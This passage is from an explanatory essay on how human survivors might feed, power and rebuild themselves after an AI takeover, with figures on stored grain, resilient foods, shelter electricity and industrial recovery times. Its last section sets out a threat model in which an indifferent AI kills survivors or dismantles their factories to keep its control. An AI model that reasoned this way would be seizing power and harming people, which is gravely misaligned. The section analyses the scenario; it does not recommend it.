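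The last refuges would not outlast the others by much. The industry would need only 1.3 doublings to grow from 9.8 petawatts to 24. If it doubled every year, people who fled to the Arctic as the tropics became deadly might gain little more than a year. But if growth stopped at around 5 petawatts, moving there could keep their descendants alive for as long as that climate lasted.

### Food when crops fail

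The world stores roughly 800 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed eight billion people for about five months, or 800,000 survivors for about 4,000 years if it didn't spoil. Dry grain in sealed containers can keep for 20 years or more, so a small group that controlled a few silos might have enough food for decades. But the AI could destroy the silos for their steel, and people living far from any silo might starve.

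For anyone without such stores, the best guide is research on food after a nuclear winter or a similar disaster. Much of it comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation whose proposals differ in how much light and industry they need.

- Frost-resistant crops such as wheat and canola could grow under a dimmed Sun in mild places. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines this for New Zealand and leaves out potatoes because frost damages their leaves.
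- Seaweed grows in weak light and needs no land or fresh water. With a large effort, substantial production could begin six months after a disaster, according to *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*. Survivors would need boats, rope and a calm coast, and couldn't eat much of some kinds because they contain too much iodine.
- Leaf protein comes from crushing green leaves, heating the juice until the protein curdles, and straining it. A tonne of fresh leaves yields very roughly 10 to 20 kilograms of protein, and an adult needs about 22 kilograms a year. A village could make it with simple tools, but would have to avoid poisonous plants.
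- Sugar can come from wood treated with acid or enzymes. A kilogram of dry wood yields about a third of a kilogram of sugar. Germany and the Soviet Union used acid to make sugar from wood in the twentieth century, so the process doesn't require advanced technology, but it does require a chemical works.
- Some bacteria feed on methane and are rich in protein. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that new factories could meet the whole world's protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years. Survivors would need a supply of natural gas, which the AI would probably want too.
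- Other bacteria feed on hydrogen, which electricity can make from water. García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues (2021), in *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation*, assess this method for disasters. It works in total darkness as long as there is power.

Most of these start-up times assume that factories, ports and power grids still work. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024), for example, relies partly on countries continuing to trade food. After a takeover, survivors would probably have little industry or trade. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) also considers the collapse of infrastructure, which is closer to the survivors' situation. For a small community without reliable electricity, stored grain, seaweed and leaf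 protein would be more realistic than bacteria.

### The electricity needed to feed a shelter

Growing a kilogram of dry hydrogen-fed bacteria takes about 0.43 kilograms of hydrogen. Making that hydrogen takes about 21 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Capturing carbon dioxide, running the tanks and drying the product might raise the total to 30. A kilogram provides about 4,000 kilocalories, so an adult who ate 2,300 kilocalories a day would need 0.575 kilograms. The power required is

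0.575 × 30 / 24 ≈ 0.7 kilowatts.

Lamp-grown crops need far more. A person's food supplies energy at an average rate of 111 watts. If lamps turn 55 percent of their electricity into light that plants can use, and the crop stores 2 percent of that light as food, then each person needs

111 / (0.55 × 0.02) ≈ 10,000 watts.

The best laboratory crops might halve this figure. Bacteria are much more efficient, but nobody could live on them alone. They are about two-thirds protein by weight, so getting 2,300 kilocalories a day from them would mean eating over 370 grams of protein, more than the body can safely process. The table assumes that bacteria supply at most a quarter of the calories.

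| Source of calories | Power per person | Power for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp-grown crops | 10 kW | 10 MW |
| One-quarter bacteria, the rest lamp-grown crops | 7.8 kW | 7.8 MW |
| One-quarter bacteria, the rest sugar from wood | 0.2 kW | 0.2 MW |

The last diet would also need a little fat and a small lamp-lit garden for vitamins. Feeding 1,000 people this way would take about 470 tonnes of dry wood a year, or the timber from roughly two and a half hectares of mature forest. Dead trees would hardly rot in a dark, frozen world, so a few square kilometres of forest could feed the shelter for a century if the AI hadn't harvested it.

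The choice of diet could decide whether a shelter was possible. In darkness, survivors might have to burn coal. A 10-megawatt power station would burn about 38,000 tonnes a year, which would take around 150 miners to dig at the productivity of a century ago. With the wood-sugar diet and another half a kilowatt per person for lighting, pumps and ventilation, the shelter would need about 2,500 tonnes a year, which ten miners could dig.

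On a hot planet with sunlight, one square kilometre of ordinary solar farm, averaging 10 watts per square metre, could supply 10 megawatts. Nearly all the power used by the lamps would turn into heat, and pumping it out might take another 3 megawatts. On a frozen planet, that heat would help keep people warm.

### What closed habitats have shown

No one has run a sealed shelter as large as survivors would need, or for as long. The longest experiments had small crews and help from outside.

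| Experiment | Crew | Longest stay | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia, 1972–73 | 3 | 180 days | Outside power and some stored food |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona, 1991–93 | 8 | 2 years | Outside power, and later added oxygen |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2017–18 | 4 at a time | 370 days in total, with crews taking turns | Outside power and some supplies |

Biosphere 2 covered 1.27 hectares and included a farm, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. In the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9 to about 14.5 percent of the air, so breathing there was like breathing high in the mountains. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The microbes released carbon dioxide, but the building's concrete absorbed much of it, so the plants couldn't use it to make oxygen. Managers eventually pumped in more oxygen.

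The farm provided about four-fifths of the crew's food. Cloudy weather and pests reduced the harvests, and the crew lost an average of about 16 percent of their body weight. Most of the pollinating insects died out. Lunar Palace 1 later recycled about 98 percent of its materials, which shows that engineers have become better at building closed systems, but it had a smaller crew and expert support just outside.

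Survivors could avoid the oxygen problem in most of the situations an AI is likely to create. On a planet that was too hot or too dark, the outside air would usually still contain plenty of oxygen, so a shelter could draw it in, filter it, and heat or cool it. A fully sealed shelter could make oxygen without plants by splitting water. Nuclear submarines do this for more than a hundred people, and their food supply usually limits how long they can stay at sea.

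Food and repairs would be harder. A shelter for 1,000 people would have 125 times as many occupants as Biosphere 2, and it would have to last for generations. An LED lamp that runs for 50,000 hours would last less than nine years at 16 hours a day, and survivors probably couldn't make new ones. Simple equipment for making hydrogen would be easier to rebuild, since factories were using it a century ago. A crude shelter that its occupants could repair might therefore outlast one filled with today's best technology, which might work well for ten years and then fail.

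### How long rebuilding would take

Estimates of how long industry would take to recover from a collapse generally range from decades to centuries if books, tools and skilled people survive. These are mostly guesses because industry has never collapsed worldwide and then recovered, so history provides only rough comparisons.

West Germany regained its prewar industrial output within about six years of the end of the Second World War, but most of its workers and many of its factories had survived. Japan began its first efforts at modern industry in the late 1860s and took about 40 years to make its own steel and warships on a large scale, with some 35 million people and the ability to buy foreign machines. Britain took about 170 years from the first practical steam engines to public electricity, without knowing in advance what it was trying to build.

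Survivors would have books and scrap, and would know which inventions worked. But there would be few of them, and much of the easy-to-reach ore and oil would be gone. A population that grew by 3 percent a year, close to the fastest rate that countries have sustained, would double every 23 years. At that rate, 800,000 people would take about 60 years to become 5 million, roughly the population of England when it began to industrialise.

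The table compares these times with the AI's growth. Each entry is the shortest doubling time for the AI's industry that would let survivors finish before it reaches a given limit. The first limit comes five doublings above today's power use, when solar panels would cover as much ground as crops do today. The second comes after about ten doublings, when heat would make outdoor life deadly across much of the world. The last column uses the second limit but assumes the AI starts with a thousandth of today's industry.

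| Time survivors need | Before panels match cropland | Before deadly heat | Before deadly heat, if the AI starts small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, for workshops and scavenged power | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| 40 years, as in Japan | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 170 years, as in Britain | 34 years | 17 years | 8.5 years |

Survivors could probably restore workshops and some electricity if the AI's industry doubled every year. They could regain modern industry only if the AI started with very little industry and doubled it about every two years, or if that industry stopped growing. If the AI's industry doubled every two weeks, the fields could be gone before spring wheat ripened.

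If the AI's industry doubled every year, survivors would do better to spend the early years moving, storing grain and preparing shelters than trying to restart steelmaking. They could still find most of what they needed as scrap, and the land might be gone before new factories were finished. If growth levelled off early, restarting steelmaking would be the better choice, because scavenged equipment would wear out over a few decades and people would need to be able to make replacements by then.

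### Would rebuilding end the AI's indifference?

Survivors who rebuilt industry would want the same metals, land and electricity as the AI, so the AI might ignore them only while that industry stayed small. This is an inference, since no study has tested how an AI in this position would behave.

The AI would have little reason to attack the survivors over resources. If 800,000 people each used as much power as the average person does now, they would need about 2 gigawatts. An AI with 640 terawatts that doubled its industry every year would add that much generating capacity in less than three minutes. It might still take the survivors' copper or clear their fields, but for the same reasons it would do so anywhere else, whether or not they had rebuilt.

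Survivors would be in more danger if they threatened the AI's control. In its notes on takeover deaths, Redwood Research suggests that an AI without total dominance might kill most people because doing so would slightly improve its chances of keeping power. A few workshops would pose little threat, but a chip factory might, because people could use the chips to build a rival AI. Survivors' safety would then depend less on how much energy they used than on what they could make with it. They might be safest with simple technology such as small dams, forges and hydrogen tanks, though they would never regain modern medicine or electronics that way.

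The contrary view is that an indifferent AI would have no reason to respond. By the time survivors had rebuilt anything significant, its industry could be thousands of times larger than humanity's is now. It could watch every settlement with a tiny share of its machines and dismantle any chip factory the survivors built without harming anyone.

Even if sparing survivors were easy, the AI might kill them if that were easier still, as Soares argues. Its choice would depend on how it treated very small risks. If it wanted to eliminate every possible threat, it would probably kill survivors even if they built nothing, because they could start later. If it ignored risks that small, survivors could rebuild quite a lot. Staying small would protect them only from an AI between these extremes, one that tolerated farmers but attacked at the first sign of advanced industry.

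The risk would probably be greatest soon after the takeover, when the AI was weakest and human weapons and computers still worked. Survivors who waited to rebuild until the AI was dominant would seem less threatening, but by then they might have no land left to build on.
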